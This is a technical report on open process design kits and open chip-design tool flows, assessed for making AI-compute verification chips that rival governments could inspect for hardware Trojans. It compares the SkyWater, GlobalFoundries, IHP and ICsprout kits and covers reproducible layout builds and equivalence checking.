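# Open process design kits and shared silicon runs for verification chips that rival states can check

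## What an open process design kit is and what a verification chip needs from it

A process design kit, or PDK, is the bundle of rules, device models, layer definitions and ready-made circuit blocks that an engineer needs to design a chip for a particular factory. Foundries, the factories that make chips to other parties' designs, treated their kits as trade secrets for decades. A foundry publishes an open PDK under a free licence, so anyone can download and use it without a non-disclosure agreement. The first one that led to real chips came out in June 2020. It covers SkyWater Technology's 130-nanometre process in Minnesota, a generation of technology that dates from about 2001. A few other foundries have since published their own.

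Most users of open kits are students, researchers and small companies, but another use comes from arms control. If two rival governments agree to limit the computing power that either puts into training AI models, each will want evidence of what goes on in the other's data centres, and neither will let foreign inspectors read its models or code. One proposed solution is a verification chip, a small security chip that sits beside the AI hardware and measures some aspect of its use. It signs the result with a secret key, so that the other side can tell a genuine report from a forged one. But a government will suspect that a foreign chip in its own data centres is being used to spy or contains a hidden switch that turns the hardware off. It will also suspect that a chip its rival made at home reports whatever the rival wants. The chip is useful only if both governments accept it, which they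 are unlikely to do while either has to take the other's word for what is inside.

### From code to die

A chip design starts as register-transfer level (RTL) code, written in a language such as SystemVerilog, which describes what the chip stores and how it computes each new value from the old ones. *SCARF* (2024), a proposal for defending chips against tampering during fabrication, divides the next stage between two teams. Front-end engineers run logic synthesis, which turns the RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. Back-end engineers then fit the netlist to limits on area, power and timing, using software to place every gate and route every wire. Most of the gates are standard cells, which are ready-made layouts of a single gate or storage element, reused thousands of times across the chip. Larger ready-made blocks such as memories, called macros, are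 placed whole. The result is the layout, a file of geometric shapes sorted by layer, usually in the GDSII format.

The designer controls the work up to this point, but mostly uses software made by others. Linux Pro Magazine's *Changing the Chip Industry* reports that, by most estimates, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA hold 75 to 90 percent of the market for chip-design tools. It adds that foundries require a final check with a proprietary tool before they start manufacturing.

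The designer then hands the layout, and control over it, to the foundry. Muldavin (2022) describes the next steps in *GF Foundry 101*, an introductory talk from the manufacturer GlobalFoundries. The foundry confirms that the shapes obey its rules and adds alignment and test structures in the strips between neighbouring chips. It also alters the designer's shapes to cancel the distortion that light and chemistry cause when a mask is projected. Software then breaks the altered shapes into simpler ones that a mask-writing machine can handle. Together, these steps are called mask data preparation. The masks are glass plates with a chrome pattern, and one product at GlobalFoundries uses between 21 and 73 of them. The foundry may have a separate mask house make them, which adds another party to the chain.

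In wafer fabrication, the foundry repeatedly coats a silicon disc with light-sensitive resist, exposes it through a mask, etches or implants the exposed areas, strips the resist, deposits new material and polishes it flat. Muldavin's example, from a 14-nanometre process, has more than 950 detailed steps; an older process has fewer, but still hundreds. The foundry measures its own test structures twice during fabrication to check that each wafer is within specification. It then saws the wafer into dies, the individual chips, and it or a contractor packages them. The designer sees none of this and receives a part whose working features are far too small to see.

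### What is in the kit and what is not

The PDK exists because of that handover. Semiconductor Engineering's *The Process Design Kit* traces it to the years when chip companies stopped owning factories. When one company both designed and made a chip, its designers could work with the people who made the transistors to analyse each one from first principles. In 1987 TSMC was founded in Taiwan as the first foundry that made chips only for others, and its customers needed assurance that their designs would work once manufactured.

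A process design kit needs at least design rules and device models. Design rules set the geometric limits of the process. Typical rules in Muldavin's talk set the minimum distance between two transistor gates, or the maximum distance from a gate to the insulation around it. Software can check a whole layout against thousands of such rules. Device models describe how the components behave electrically, so a simulator can predict a circuit's currents and delays before it is built. Foundries later added libraries of standard cells with measured timings, and checks for patterns that obey every design rule but still print badly.

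A PDK describes which shapes the foundry will accept and how the resulting devices will behave. It does not include the process recipe, which is the foundry's instructions for making the wafer (the doses, temperatures, times, chemistries and machine settings). Muldavin's diagram of the factory floor shows masks and recipes as separate inputs.

A comparison makes the gap plain. Transistors of one polarity sit in a region of silicon known as a p-well, which contains added boron atoms. For SkyWater's process, whose name is SKY130, SkyWater's *Criteria & Assumptions* gives the peak concentration of those atoms as 4 × 10¹⁷ per cubic centimetre and the depth of the well as 0.75 micrometres. Stanford's *EE410 CMOS Process Documents* (2008), the handout for a course in which students make working transistors, has this for its own p-well:

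- Implant boron at an energy of 180 kiloelectronvolts and a dose of 5 × 10¹² ions per square centimetre, with the beam tilted by 7 degrees.
- Implant boron again at 50 kiloelectronvolts and 1.4 × 10¹², at the same tilt.
- Strip the resist, clean the wafers in a prescribed series of acid baths, and heat them at 1,000 °C in nitrogen for one hour.

SkyWater's numbers give the properties of the finished silicon, whereas Stanford's give the process settings used to make it. Many combinations of dose, energy and heating would produce much the same well, so a factory that has only the target must find a combination that suits its own equipment. Even a full recipe may need to be adjusted for the equipment. According to Stanford's change log, the course cut the energy of its deep implant from 200 to 180 kiloelectronvolts in 1999 because the implanter was unreliable at the higher setting.

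The kit and the recipe overlap slightly. SkyWater's page also gives a few implant angles, which are machine settings, and SkyWater's *Masks* lists each mask the process uses and its purpose. An experienced process engineer could infer a good deal from these details, but nobody could run a wafer from them.

SkyWater has given anyone the means to design for its process, but it has not published the process itself. People close to the subject often write as if it had. Edwards, in *Google/SkyWater and the Promise of the Open PDK*, calls SKY130 the "first ever fully open-source silicon foundry process description", Linux Pro Magazine calls it "a real manufacturing process, available to anyone", and one of Muldavin's slides describes the foundry carrying out its steps "as outlined in the PDK". The difference hardly matters to a student who wants a chip, since SkyWater will make it, but it matters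 a great deal to a government that does not trust the factory.

At least one group has tried to publish a manufacturing process, which is a different kind of project. NLnet's *LibreSilicon* describes an effort, grant-funded from 2019 to 2022, to write an open manufacturing standard that would let any factory make the same layout once it had calibrated its equipment to the standard.

### Why kits were secret, and how one came out

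The *NSF Integrated Circuit Research, Education and Workforce Development Workshop Final Report* (2023) explains that many foundries release a PDK only to customers who have committed to manufacture, because they want a real project in return for their time and they fear leaks. The report accepts these reasons as legitimate but notes that a team without a PDK cannot judge whether a process suits its design, and so cannot commit.

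Edwards, who worked at Efabless when it organised shared production runs for SKY130, also gives a less flattering reason. A foundry has to support its kit in the file formats of each design tool its customers use, so it prefers few tools, which suits the few large tool vendors. Edwards considers the secrets themselves of little value, at least for older processes, because the machinery largely determines the numbers and a competitor could easily duplicate them.

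From the late 1980s, the American chip-brokering service MOSIS offered a partial kit with deliberately loose design rules, which hid the true limits of the foundries behind it. MOSIS kept the device models under non-disclosure agreements. Universities made other partial kits, such as FreePDK45, which were good for teaching but couldn't be used to make chips because they matched no foundry's process.

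Linux Pro Magazine traces SKY130 to around 2018, when the technology entrepreneur Jeff Carr walked into SkyWater and asked what the factory would cost. Carr did not buy it, but in 2019 he showed SkyWater's kit on a laptop to two engineers in a Paris restaurant, and the magazine dates the opening of the kit to that dinner. Edwards recalls nearly a year of negotiations before the public launch. Kosier, SkyWater's chief technology officer, writes in *SKY's the Limit with the SKY130 Open-Source PDK* that SkyWater licensed the technology to Google, which then released it. *Open Source Process Design Kit from Google, SkyWater technologies and partners released* (2020), by the engineering firm Antmicro, describes how Antmicro converted the data for release together with Google and Efabless.

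Tim Ansell of Google announced the kit in an online talk on 30 June 2020. *Produce your own physical chips. For free. In the Open* (Wagner, 2020), published the same day, reported that it was the first open kit from which a foundry would actually make chips. The kit came under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive software licence, and contained the foundry's exact design rules and device models. Google also paid for production runs, which had made chips from 360 designs by November 2023, according to its *Open source PDKs joining the Linux Foundation's CHIPS Alliance* (2023).

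An open kit lets designers publish an entire design, including the layout. Edwards mentions this as a convenience for them, but for a verification chip it is the most important consequence. Under a closed kit, the layout contains the foundry's confidential cells, so rival governments could read the RTL but could not freely show their own experts, or each other, the shapes the factory was supposed to make.

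Miller and Kassem argue in *Open Source ASICs take a Giant Leap Forward* that openness improves security, because engineers around the world can examine an open design and are more likely to find and fix its weaknesses. That is a fair argument about the design files, but it does not cover the wafer, which is made in a factory in a particular country. SkyWater (2020) advertised itself as US-owned, US-based and accredited by the US Department of Defense as a trusted supplier, which would reassure an American buyer but not a Chinese or Russian inspector.

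### The adversary

The threat is therefore narrow. All parties have studied and agreed to the public design, and they hold identical copies of the layout, but the state that hosts the foundry then has the chip altered after the handover. Such a malicious change to a chip's circuitry is called a hardware Trojan. It might leak the signing key or make the chip approve a false measurement when given a secret cue.

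Security researchers have studied nearly this situation for years as the problem of the untrusted foundry. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) assumes that every step from the RTL to final testing can be trusted except those the foundry performs. *T-TER* (2019) makes the same assumption and also assumes that the attacker has the complete layout. It argues that the threat is serious because the cost of a leading-edge factory makes outsourcing a necessity "even for nation states". *SCARF* sorts possible Trojans by whether they add, remove or substitute circuitry.

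Deciding how capable an attacker to assume is harder. A fully malicious foundry could do almost anything, from rearranging the layout to changing the doping of a few transistors without altering any visible shape. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) write in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* that "no practical defenses are feasible" against an attacker without limits. They therefore study one who only swaps standard cells for others from the same library, which a single employee with access to the files could do.

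Restrictions of this kind make the research tractable, but some are unrealistic when the attacker is a state. *T-TER* excludes an attacker who reconstructs the source code from the layout, inserts a Trojan and generates a whole new layout, on the grounds that manufacturing contracts leave no time for it. But the source code of an open verification chip is already public, and a government that controls the foundry may be able to extend the schedule. Openness therefore helps the attacker somewhat, but it is probably still a net benefit, because the foundry has the kit and the layout in any case, while inspectors would otherwise have neither.

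Cost is also a weaker restraint. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) considers a foundry that uses a second set of masks to put its Trojan into only part of a batch, which is worthwhile once the gain exceeds the cost of the masks. The gain very likely would exceed that cost for a state trying to cheat on an AI treaty.

### The two tests

A rival government facing this adversary can gain confidence in two ways, and each later step from kit to finished chip affects one or both.

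An open PDK gives a rival a reference for checking that a die matches the published layout, but inspectors still have to see inside the chip. The practical high-resolution methods involve grinding or etching the die and photographing it under an electron microscope, which usually destroys it, so the chips that go into service are ones nobody has opened. If five dies in a batch of a hundred carry a Trojan and inspectors take apart ten at random, they will miss all five about 58 percent of the time, even if they never misread an image.

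**Can a rival make the chip itself?** A government that makes its own copies from the agreed files no longer depends on a foreign foundry for the verification chips in its data centres. It needs a factory whose process accepts the layout and yields devices that behave as the models predict, but the kit does not include the recipe for that process. If it succeeds, the other government would then rely on reports from a chip its rival had made, and would want to put that chip through the first test.

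## Choosing a process: what each open kit publishes and withholds

Governments that want a chip both sides can inspect have few factories to choose from. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* (2025) names four open kits for processes that make real chips: GlobalFoundries' at 180 nanometres, SkyWater's and IHP's at 130, and one from the Chinese foundry ICsprout at 55. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* (2026) notes that the widely used ASAP7 kit, like FreePDK45, doesn't describe any real factory's process. Nobody has published an open kit for a real advanced process, and only the foundries that run such processes could.

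A chip that takes measurements and signs them can be small and slow by current standards, so the age of these processes is not much of a handicap. Their age may even help, because older processes produce larger features, which are easier to photograph. The kits differ more in who controls the factory and how much of the finished chip the public files describe.

### Who owns and hosts each foundry

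IonQ, an American maker of quantum computers, bought SkyWater for $1.8 billion on 31 July 2026, the day the US Federal Trade Commission cleared the deal. The commission's leaders had disagreed over whether to impose conditions (Godoy 2026, *FTC approves IonQ acquisition of SkyWater semiconductor foundry*). SkyWater is now a subsidiary with the same chief executive (Petersen 2026, *IonQ Acquires SkyWater Technology*). It keeps its name and will go on serving outside customers from the United States (Evertiq 2026, *IonQ receives approval to complete $1.8B acquisition of SkyWater*). Little has changed for a Chinese or Russian inspector, since the factory is in Minnesota either way. But a buyer who needs a steady supply of chips for a decade now has reason to worry that the factory's owner has its own products to build.

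GlobalFoundries is headquartered in New York State. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi government investment company, kept most of the foundry's shares when it went public in 2021. GlobalFoundries has factories on three continents, but the kit's front page, Google and GlobalFoundries' *GlobalFoundries GF180MCU Open Source PDK*, refers only to "GlobalFoundries's facility" for this process. A rival government would have to ask which factory that is to learn which country's laws and security services could reach the wafers.

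IHP is a research institute in Frankfurt (Oder), on Germany's border with Poland, and a member of the publicly funded Leibniz Association. It runs a pilot line around the clock for prototypes and small production runs.

The Zhejiang provincial government and Zhejiang University founded ICsprout in 2021. One of ICsprout's stated reasons for writing its own kit is to avoid "the influence of overseas open-source tapeout policies". (A tapeout is the handover of a finished layout to the factory.) Chinese designers evidently worry about losing access to American and European foundries, much as an American government would worry about relying on a Chinese one. None of the four host countries is neutral between Washington and Beijing, and even Germany, which comes nearest, is an American ally.

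### The kits side by side

The table combines IHP's two kits, because SG13CMOS5L is a cut-down relative of SG13G2.

| | SKY130 (SkyWater) | GF180MCU (GlobalFoundries) | SG13G2 and SG13CMOS5L (IHP) | ICsprout 55 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design rules | Published | Published, except rules for generated layers | Published; the open checker covered 85% in 2025 | ICsprout describes them; the first release did not list them |
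| Device models | Published | Published | Published, fitted to measurements | As for design rules |
| Mask list | Published | Published, with each mask marked as drawn or generated | Process layers described | Not listed |
| Full cell layouts | Published | Published | Published | Left out of the first release; no later release announced |
| Input/output cells | Empty in 2020, since added | Published | Published | Published without layouts |
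| SRAM (working memory) | Empty in 2020, since added | Published | Ten ready-made blocks | Planned |
| Non-volatile memory | Resistive memory as an option; flash library empty | Marking layer for write-once cells; rewritable cells unsupported | Planned | None in the kit |
| Wiring extraction | Rule tables since September 2020 | Set-up files for open tools | First tool release in 2025 | Not listed |
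| Fill and other generated shapes | SkyWater's fill generator under non-disclosure in 2020 | Generation rules cited by document number only | Fill scripts | Not listed |
| Measured silicon data | Validation results promised | Validation results promised | Chips from past runs available on loan | One working system reported |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Production status | Experimental preview | Experimental preview | SG13G2 process qualified for low volumes; SG13CMOS5L kit new in 2026 | Preview; commercial production prohibited |

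### Cell layouts, and the case of ICsprout

A standard cell comes as several files that describe the same gate for different purposes. Herman (2025), in *Open-source process design kit based on IHP-SG13G2 technology*, lists six for each of IHP's cells: a logic description, a timing table, an outline, two circuit netlists and the full GDSII layout. Placement software needs only the outline, which gives the cell's size, the position of its pins and the areas that wires must avoid. An inspector with a microscope needs the layout, because no other file shows the shapes of the transistors.

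ICsprout released its kit in October 2025 with the ECOS Team, a group centred on the Chinese Academy of Sciences that builds open chip-design software. In *ICsprout 55nm Open Source PDK Officially Released!*, the ECOS Team said the kit contained input/output cells and standard cells "excluding GDS files", which hold the layouts, plus outlines for placement and routing. It promised to release the rest gradually.

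The layouts do not seem to have been announced as released since then, and it is unclear whether the design rules have been released. ICsprout's documentation describes a complete kit with design-rule files and device models, but the ECOS Team's list did not include them, and the public repository does not appear to contain them.

The factory can make working chips. F-Si, a European group that promotes open chip design, dates the kit's first test chip to June 2025. In April 2026, *Democratizing Silicon* (Benini, 2026) still described practical designs as "still a bit far away", but by August *ECOS Studio* (Wang 王, 2026) had reported a working chip with a RISC-V processor running at 100 megahertz. A working chip does not show that the cell layouts are public, because a foundry can accept a design that contains only cell outlines and insert its private cells before making the masks. Foundries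 commonly do this for customers who lack the full library.

If ICsprout made a verification chip on those terms, inspectors would have a public file giving the position of every cell and the route of every wire between cells. They could strip the chip layer by layer and compare that wiring with the file, shape by shape. But they would have nothing to compare with their photographs of the transistors and short wires inside each cell.

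Inspectors could catch some alterations by comparing copies of the same cell, since a chip uses the same few dozen cells many thousands of times and the placement file shows where each one belongs. If 1,999 of 2,000 copies of a gate look alike, the odd one needs explaining. But this comparison fails if the foundry has altered every copy of a cell, and it is weak for a cell that occurs only two or three times. The inspectors could also trace the transistors in one copy of each cell to work out what the circuit does, which is manageable for a library the size of IHP's, with 84 cells. Tracing would confirm that each cell computes the right function, but a cell can do that and still contain an extra path that leaks the bit it holds.

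The obvious remedy is for ICsprout to publish the layouts. If it refused, it could give them to both governments in confidence before manufacture. Layouts supplied after the inspectors have opened a chip are worth very little as a reference, since the foundry could draw them to match whatever it had made.

Another option is for someone else to draw the cells. *An Open-Source Standard-Cell Library for IHP 130nm Developed by Students* describes a library of 220 cells that 19 students in a graduate course at ETH Zurich designed for IHP's process and published. If a class can do this, two governments certainly can, and they would know every shape in the library because they had drawn it. But the students worked from IHP's design rules and device models, and an outsider probably could not get the equivalent for ICsprout from public files.

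### SKY130's gaps, then and now

SKY130 was far from complete when it came out in 2020. SkyWater PDK's *Known Issues* lists empty placeholders in place of the libraries for input/output cells, SRAM and flash memory. SkyWater offered two other groups of files only under a non-disclosure agreement. One group supported Cadence's layout editor. The other supported Calibre, the checking program whose results many foundries treat as final, and included the generator for fill, the dummy shapes that even out each layer's density.

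Much of this has since become available. Ansell (2020) added tables of mask, antenna and wiring-extraction rules within three months of the launch. The kit now includes input/output cells, and a recent change log at foss-eda-tools shows volunteers still correcting and extending the cells' files. Edwards (2025) maintains build instructions with options for SRAM and resistive memory. Cadence has released its own open kit for the process, which SkyWater announced as teaching material. Researchers have also used Cadence's openly licensed cells beyond teaching, for instance in *Silicon Aware Neural Networks* (2026), a study of circuits that compute neural networks directly in logic gates.

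The flash library is probably still empty. It is less clear whether the Calibre files are still unreleased. The list of known issues marks them as unreleased, but it also describes the input/output libraries as empty, which is no longer true, so nobody can have updated it for some time. If the files are still confidential, a rival government can check a layout against SkyWater's rules with open tools but cannot repeat the check that SkyWater relies on.

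Google and SkyWater's *Welcome to SkyWater SKY130 PDK's documentation!* still described the kit as an "experimental preview" in August 2026, six years after the launch, and the two companies were still promising to publish the results of their silicon validation.

Most designers do not use SkyWater's files exactly as published. They use a version that Edwards's software, open_pdks, has rebuilt for open design tools, a process Edwards compares to compiling a large program. A mistake or a malicious edit could enter at that stage. In September 2025 Edwards corrected an innocent error in the GlobalFoundries kit, a faulty entry for one of the input/output cells that had spoiled the timing files of both the original library and an extension to it. The correction is on the public record. IHP distributes its kit ready-built, so inspectors have one less conversion to check.

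### Masks that the designer never draws

An inspector who has every cell layout will still find patterns on the chip that appear in no designer's file. The GF180MCU PDK's *Topological Level Definitions* separates the layers that a designer draws from those that the foundry generates from them by rule, and the masks come from both. GlobalFoundries discloses more about this than most foundries do. Its mask table, *Mask Layer Numbering*, marks each mask as drawn, generated or a mixture. For example, the designer draws the deep n-well, while the foundry generates the masks for the implants that set the voltage at which the 3.3-volt transistors switch on.

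The manual does not give the rules for generating the implant masks. Its chapter on the subject, *Generated Layer and Generation rules*, is a single sentence that refers the reader to a specification by number. A rival government therefore knows that the masks exist but cannot work out from public files what should be on them. This gap matters because an implant changes how a transistor behaves without changing its outline.

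IHP discloses more about fill, since its kit includes the scripts that generate it. If the parties run those scripts themselves and agree on the output, the dummy shapes become part of the reference. Otherwise the inspectors would have to accept thousands of small, unexplained metal shapes as harmless.

The parties must also specify which variant of a process they mean, because a name like "GF180MCU" is ambiguous on its own. GF180MCU comes in four variants that differ in the number and thickness of their metal layers, and a designer cannot mix them. VLSIDA's *GlobalFoundries 180 nm MCU Open-Source PDK (gf180mcu)* recommends variant C for general digital work, but Wafer.Space, the shared-wafer service for this process, was using variant D when Edwards listed the options in September 2025.

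### Memory and connections to the outside

A verification chip needs working memory and a place to keep its signing key when the power is off. Working memory is no longer a problem at SkyWater, GlobalFoundries or IHP. Yazici's *IHP OpenPDK Roadmap* lists ready-made SRAM blocks in ten sizes, and IHP publishes their layouts. Outside contributions to the GlobalFoundries kit include a one-kilobyte SRAM block, listed in the change notes of Open_PDKs. ICsprout hopes that other companies or volunteers will adapt a memory generator to its process.

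Permanent storage is the weakest part of all four kits. SkyWater's kit has the resistive memory option, which stores a bit as a change in a material's electrical resistance. GlobalFoundries' manual defines a layer for marking write-once cells, but its *Drawn layer definition and abbreviation* says that the layers for rewritable cells come from an outside vendor and that the kit does not support them. IHP has write-once and resistive memory on its roadmap. ICsprout's 55-nanometre process has embedded flash, but the open kit does not include it.

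If permanent memory is unavailable, a designer could put the key in a second chip, which would then need the same inspection as the first. Alternatively, the first chip could derive the key each time it starts from tiny random differences between its transistors. This method avoids storing the key and works with ordinary SRAM, but it needs extra circuitry to correct bits that change from one start to the next.

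A chip's input/output cells determine which signals it can receive, and those in the open kits are ordinary digital and analogue connections. *Toward Open-Source Chiplets for HPC and AI* notes that open designs often use slow digital interfaces because no open versions of the fast ones exist yet. A chip built this way could sign a power reading or a summary prepared by other equipment. It probably could not keep up with the raw traffic between AI accelerators, so an agreement that depended on monitoring that traffic would need closed components somewhere in the path.

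### Checks, models and measured chips

Passing the public checks does not guarantee that a foundry will accept a layout. IHP's open checker covered 85 percent of the design rules in 2025, by Yazici's count, and Herman warns designers that it is "only a foundry precheck". If IHP's own check then finds an error, somebody has to change the layout after both governments have approved it. The change may be trivial, but this is when a malicious edit would be easiest to pass off as a correction. The parties would have to plan for a second round of approval.

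Wiring extraction could help inspectors check a working chip without cutting it open. Software estimates the resistance and capacitance of each wire from its shape, and a simulator uses the results to predict how fast signals travel. Inspectors could then compare those predictions with measurements on the chip. The comparison also requires good device models. IHP measures transistors at a range of temperatures and includes the statistical spread in its models, so a user can tell how much variation between chips is normal. Herman also reports that community members have found faults in the models, which is an argument for publishing them.

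Unlike the other foundries, IHP keeps chips from its publicly funded runs and lends them to anyone who signs an agreement. A loan can last several years, and a borrower who loses or breaks a sample owes IHP a written explanation but no penalty. An inspection team could therefore practise on real dies from the process long before any treaty exists. IHP may not have expected borrowers to grind down chips deliberately, and borrowers outside the European Union have to deal with customs and export rules, but borrowing is the cheapest way for a government to start testing how well its laboratories can read such a chip.

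### What the licence and the warnings mean for a state

All four kits use the Apache 2.0 licence, whose copyright grant is irrevocable, so a government that has downloaded a kit can keep, study and modify it even if the foundry later withdraws it or changes ownership. The exception is ICsprout's documentation, which ICsprout (2025) places under a Creative Commons licence that bars commercial use, a restriction unlikely to affect arms inspectors. The Apache licence does not give anyone the right to have chips made, so a foundry or its government can still refuse a customer.

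Google and SkyWater, and Google and GlobalFoundries, warn in almost the same words that the open kit is for test chips and early checks, although customers have made many commercial chips with the underlying process. The factory's ability to run the process is well established, so the doubt is about whether the published files describe it accurately. ICsprout is more restrictive. It prohibits commercial mass production, says the kit has not passed reliability certification, and expects for the foreseeable future to support only small test batches for teaching and research. IHP considers the SG13G2 process itself qualified for low-volume products.

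An agreement covering every large data centre might need many thousands of chips over several years. None of these foundries' open kits comes with a promise to supply that many, so the governments would have to negotiate a contract. They should insist that its terms do not reintroduce confidential files.

### What speaks for each kit

IHP's kit is currently the best of the four for inspection. IHP has published layouts for cells, connections and memory, scripts for fill, and models fitted to measurements. It also lends out chips, and its host country is neither of the main rivals. SG13CMOS5L, a reduced version of IHP's SG13G2 process, may suit a verification chip better than the full process. The developer dnltz (2026), who prepared it for use in an automated layout flow, describes it as SG13G2 without the fast bipolar transistors and with five metal layers instead of seven. A digital security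 chip doesn't need the bipolar transistors, and an inspector would have fewer layers to strip. FOSSi Foundation (2026) called the kit "brand new" in March, but reported the first submitted designs a month later. The main practical drawback of SG13CMOS5L is its lack of permanent memory.

More people have designed with SKY130 than with any other open kit, and they have had longer to find its errors. It is also the only one of the four with an open route to rewritable non-volatile memory. Its drawback is political, because if the United States is a party to the agreement, the other side will be inspecting a chip made in its rival's territory.

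GF180MCU has the largest features. Benini describes it as a high-voltage technology whose transistors are actually 500 nanometres long, which makes them easy to image but means the same design takes up more silicon. The kit is in active use, and the IEEE SSCS chose it for a 2026 design contest, the *SSCS "PICO" Open-Source Chipathon*. Inspectors can see from its table of masks exactly what information they lack. GlobalFoundries could make the kit considerably more suitable for verification by publishing the one specification that the manual cites.

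Governments willing to accept an even older process have a fifth option. The Japanese non-profit OpenSUSI has released a kit for a one-micrometre process from the manufacturer Tokai Rika. *OpenSUSI Open Source Ecosystem in Japan* (Okamura, 2026) presents the kit as an addition to the better-known ones. A good optical microscope can resolve features of that size, so inspectors would need far less equipment. Intel made its 486 processor at about the same scale in 1989, which suggests that a modest signing chip would be possible, though it would be large and slow.

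ICsprout's kit has the smallest features and the least complete files, so it ranks last if inspection is the only criterion. It still matters because it is the only one of these kits from a foundry in China, and an agreement between the United States and China may well need a Chinese factory that can make the chip. The missing layouts are the largest obstacle but also the easiest to remove, since ICsprout must already have them to make chips.

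## Turning the design into a layout that every party can rebuild

Once two governments have agreed on a kit and on the RTL, software has to turn that code into a layout. The layout has tens of thousands of cells or more, too many to check by eye, and either government may suspect that the other's engineers, or the people who wrote the software, secretly added something. With open tools, both governments can run every step themselves. To agree on a layout, both can build it from the same sources and confirm that they get the same file, or one can build it and the other can prove that it computes what the RTL describes.

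### The open tool flow

Yosys, a free program, does logic synthesis with the kit's standard cells. On its own it reads mainly Verilog, but most large designs use the newer SystemVerilog, so engineers either convert the code first or add a reader called Yosys-slang. Both parties have to trust the converter or reader too, because a mistake in either one changes the design before any later check begins.

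OpenROAD takes the netlist from Yosys, draws up a floorplan and power grid, places the cells, builds the network that distributes the clock and routes the remaining wires. Many designers run both programs through LibreLane, which calls each tool in turn from one configuration file. FOSSi Foundation's *Announcing the Release of LibreLane* (2025) presents LibreLane as the successor to OpenLane, a flow from Efabless, a company that has since closed.

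The tutorial *Module 4* from Silicon Sprint AUC takes an encryption block for SKY130 through the last part of this flow. OpenROAD plugs the gaps between working cells with filler cells, which contain no logic, and tests the timing under nine combinations of manufacturing variation, temperature and voltage. Two separately written programs, Magic and KLayout, then each convert the result to GDSII. KLayout compares the two files layer by layer with an exclusive-or (XOR) operation, which leaves only the areas that one file covers and the other does not, and in the tutorial it finds no such areas.

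Magic and KLayout then each run a design-rule check, because each covers a slightly different part of SkyWater's rules. The last physical check is layout versus schematic (LVS). Magic extracts a circuit from the shapes in the layout, and another program, Netgen, compares that circuit with the netlist the layout was supposed to implement. LVS catches a missing or misplaced connection, but it cannot catch a gate added by a tampered copy of Yosys, because the extra gate would be in both the netlist and the layout.

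| Step | Open tools | What a second party can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | Yosys | The netlist, as text or by logical proof |
| Placement and routing | OpenROAD | The position of every cell and wire |
| Writing the layout | Magic, KLayout | The shapes on each layer, by XOR |
| Design-rule check | Magic, KLayout | The list of violations |
| Layout versus schematic | Magic, Netgen | Whether the circuits match |
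| Equivalence with the RTL | EQY | A proof, or an input on which the two differ |

Engineers also make some changes by hand. In the tutorial, some gates drove more load than their limits allowed, one by about 50%. Listing 14 extra buffers (cells that strengthen a signal without changing it) in the configuration file cut the violations from 19 to three, and the tutorial went on to the physical checks with those three left. Such lists are normal, but both governments need to have them. Otherwise the second one to build the chip will get a different layout and have no innocent explanation for the difference.

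### Building the same file twice

A reproducible build fixes everything that could affect the layout: the RTL, the kit, the configuration, the exact version of every tool and any random seeds the tools use. If two parties run the build on their own computers and get the same layout, neither has edited it by hand.

FOSSi Foundation's *A powerful and versatile ASIC infrastructure library* states LibreLane's aim as "same tools, same flow, same configuration; same result". LibreLane uses Nix, a package manager that installs exact versions of programs and their dependencies. Wafer.Space's project template, as VLSIDA describes it, already fixes both the branch of LibreLane and the modified copy of the GlobalFoundries kit that the service has validated. OpenROAD's own build follows the same principle and by default prefers outside code that is "pinned, mirrored, reproducible".

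Fixing the versions is not always enough. In the forum thread *Non-determinism with OpenROAD*, a developer reported that Yosys behaved differently in two runs of a SKY130 processor design, on one machine with identical input. A colleague's workaround was to sort the modules before the affected step. One participant objected that sorting would hide the fault, since everything before that step was supposed to be deterministic already. The apparent cause was a list that the program kept in order of memory address, and the operating system can assign addresses differently on every run.

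A fault like this is harmless to most designers, who just want a working chip. Rival governments would be unable to tell it from tampering until somebody had traced it. The thread also mentions known problems when the two runs use different computers, or inputs that are equivalent but not identical. Governments would use different computers, so they should rehearse the build on an unimportant design first.

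Some differences between layout files have no effect on the chip. GDSII files contain dates, for instance, so two files with identical shapes can still differ byte for byte. An XOR comparison of the shapes ignores the dates. If the shapes differ, the parties can at least see where on the chip.

If both governments run the same compromised version of Yosys, their layouts will match even though both are compromised. A reproducible build shows only that the file came from the agreed tools, so the tools need checking separately.

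### Proving that a layout matches the RTL

The alternative is to accept a layout from any source, including closed tools or the rival's own engineers. Inspectors extract the circuit from the layout, use LVS to match it to a netlist, and then prove that this netlist does the same thing as the RTL. Unlike simulation, the proof covers every possible input.

The open tool for the last step is EQY, from YosysHQ, the company behind Yosys. YosysHQ's *Getting Started* gives, as an example of its use, checking that a synthesis tool has not changed what a design does. Engelhardt (2023), in *New Open Source Design Verification Tools from YosysHQ*, walked through a small SKY130 design:

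- EQY reads the RTL and the netlist and looks for wires with the same name in both.
- It cuts both designs into small pieces at those wires and pairs the pieces up.
- A solver tries to prove each pair equivalent. Where a piece stores data, the proof can use induction: if the two versions have agreed for the last few clock cycles, they must also agree on the next.
- If every pair passes, the two designs are equivalent as a whole.

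Cutting the design into pieces keeps the problem manageable, but it relies on signal names matching on both sides. A different synthesis tool may reuse a name for a signal with another meaning, or renumber the states of a control circuit, and the engineer then has to tell EQY how the two sides correspond. Cutting the design into pieces that are too small can also make the proof fail on a correct design. For example, if a signal is always the opposite of its neighbour, a proof that cuts between them fails because it can't use that fact.

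Aggressive optimisation makes all of this worse. Slides from ISPD, the International Symposium on Physical Design, describe designers of large commercial chips giving up speed, power or area so that equivalence checking will still work. This sacrifice matters less for a verification chip than for a phone processor, because a verification chip has speed to spare. The parties could forbid the optimisations that cause these problems, such as moving logic across registers.

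Some tampering can survive a successful equivalence proof. RTL can leave a value undefined, typically for an input that should never occur, so that the synthesis tool can choose whichever value gives the simplest circuit. YosysHQ's *Equivalence and X-Propagation* explains that EQY treats an undefined value in the RTL as equal to any value in the netlist. A malicious tool could therefore choose a value that helps an attacker who later supplies the supposedly impossible input. Defining every value in the RTL guards against this but takes a little more chip area.

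An attacker can also add circuitry that affects no output. For example, an added register could copy the signing key and drive a long wire that connects to nothing. Every output would stay the same, so the proof could still succeed, but the chip's power consumption would now vary with the key. Inspectors should therefore also search the netlist for gates that lead to no output. A simple program can list them all, and an untampered synthesis tool would have deleted most of them.

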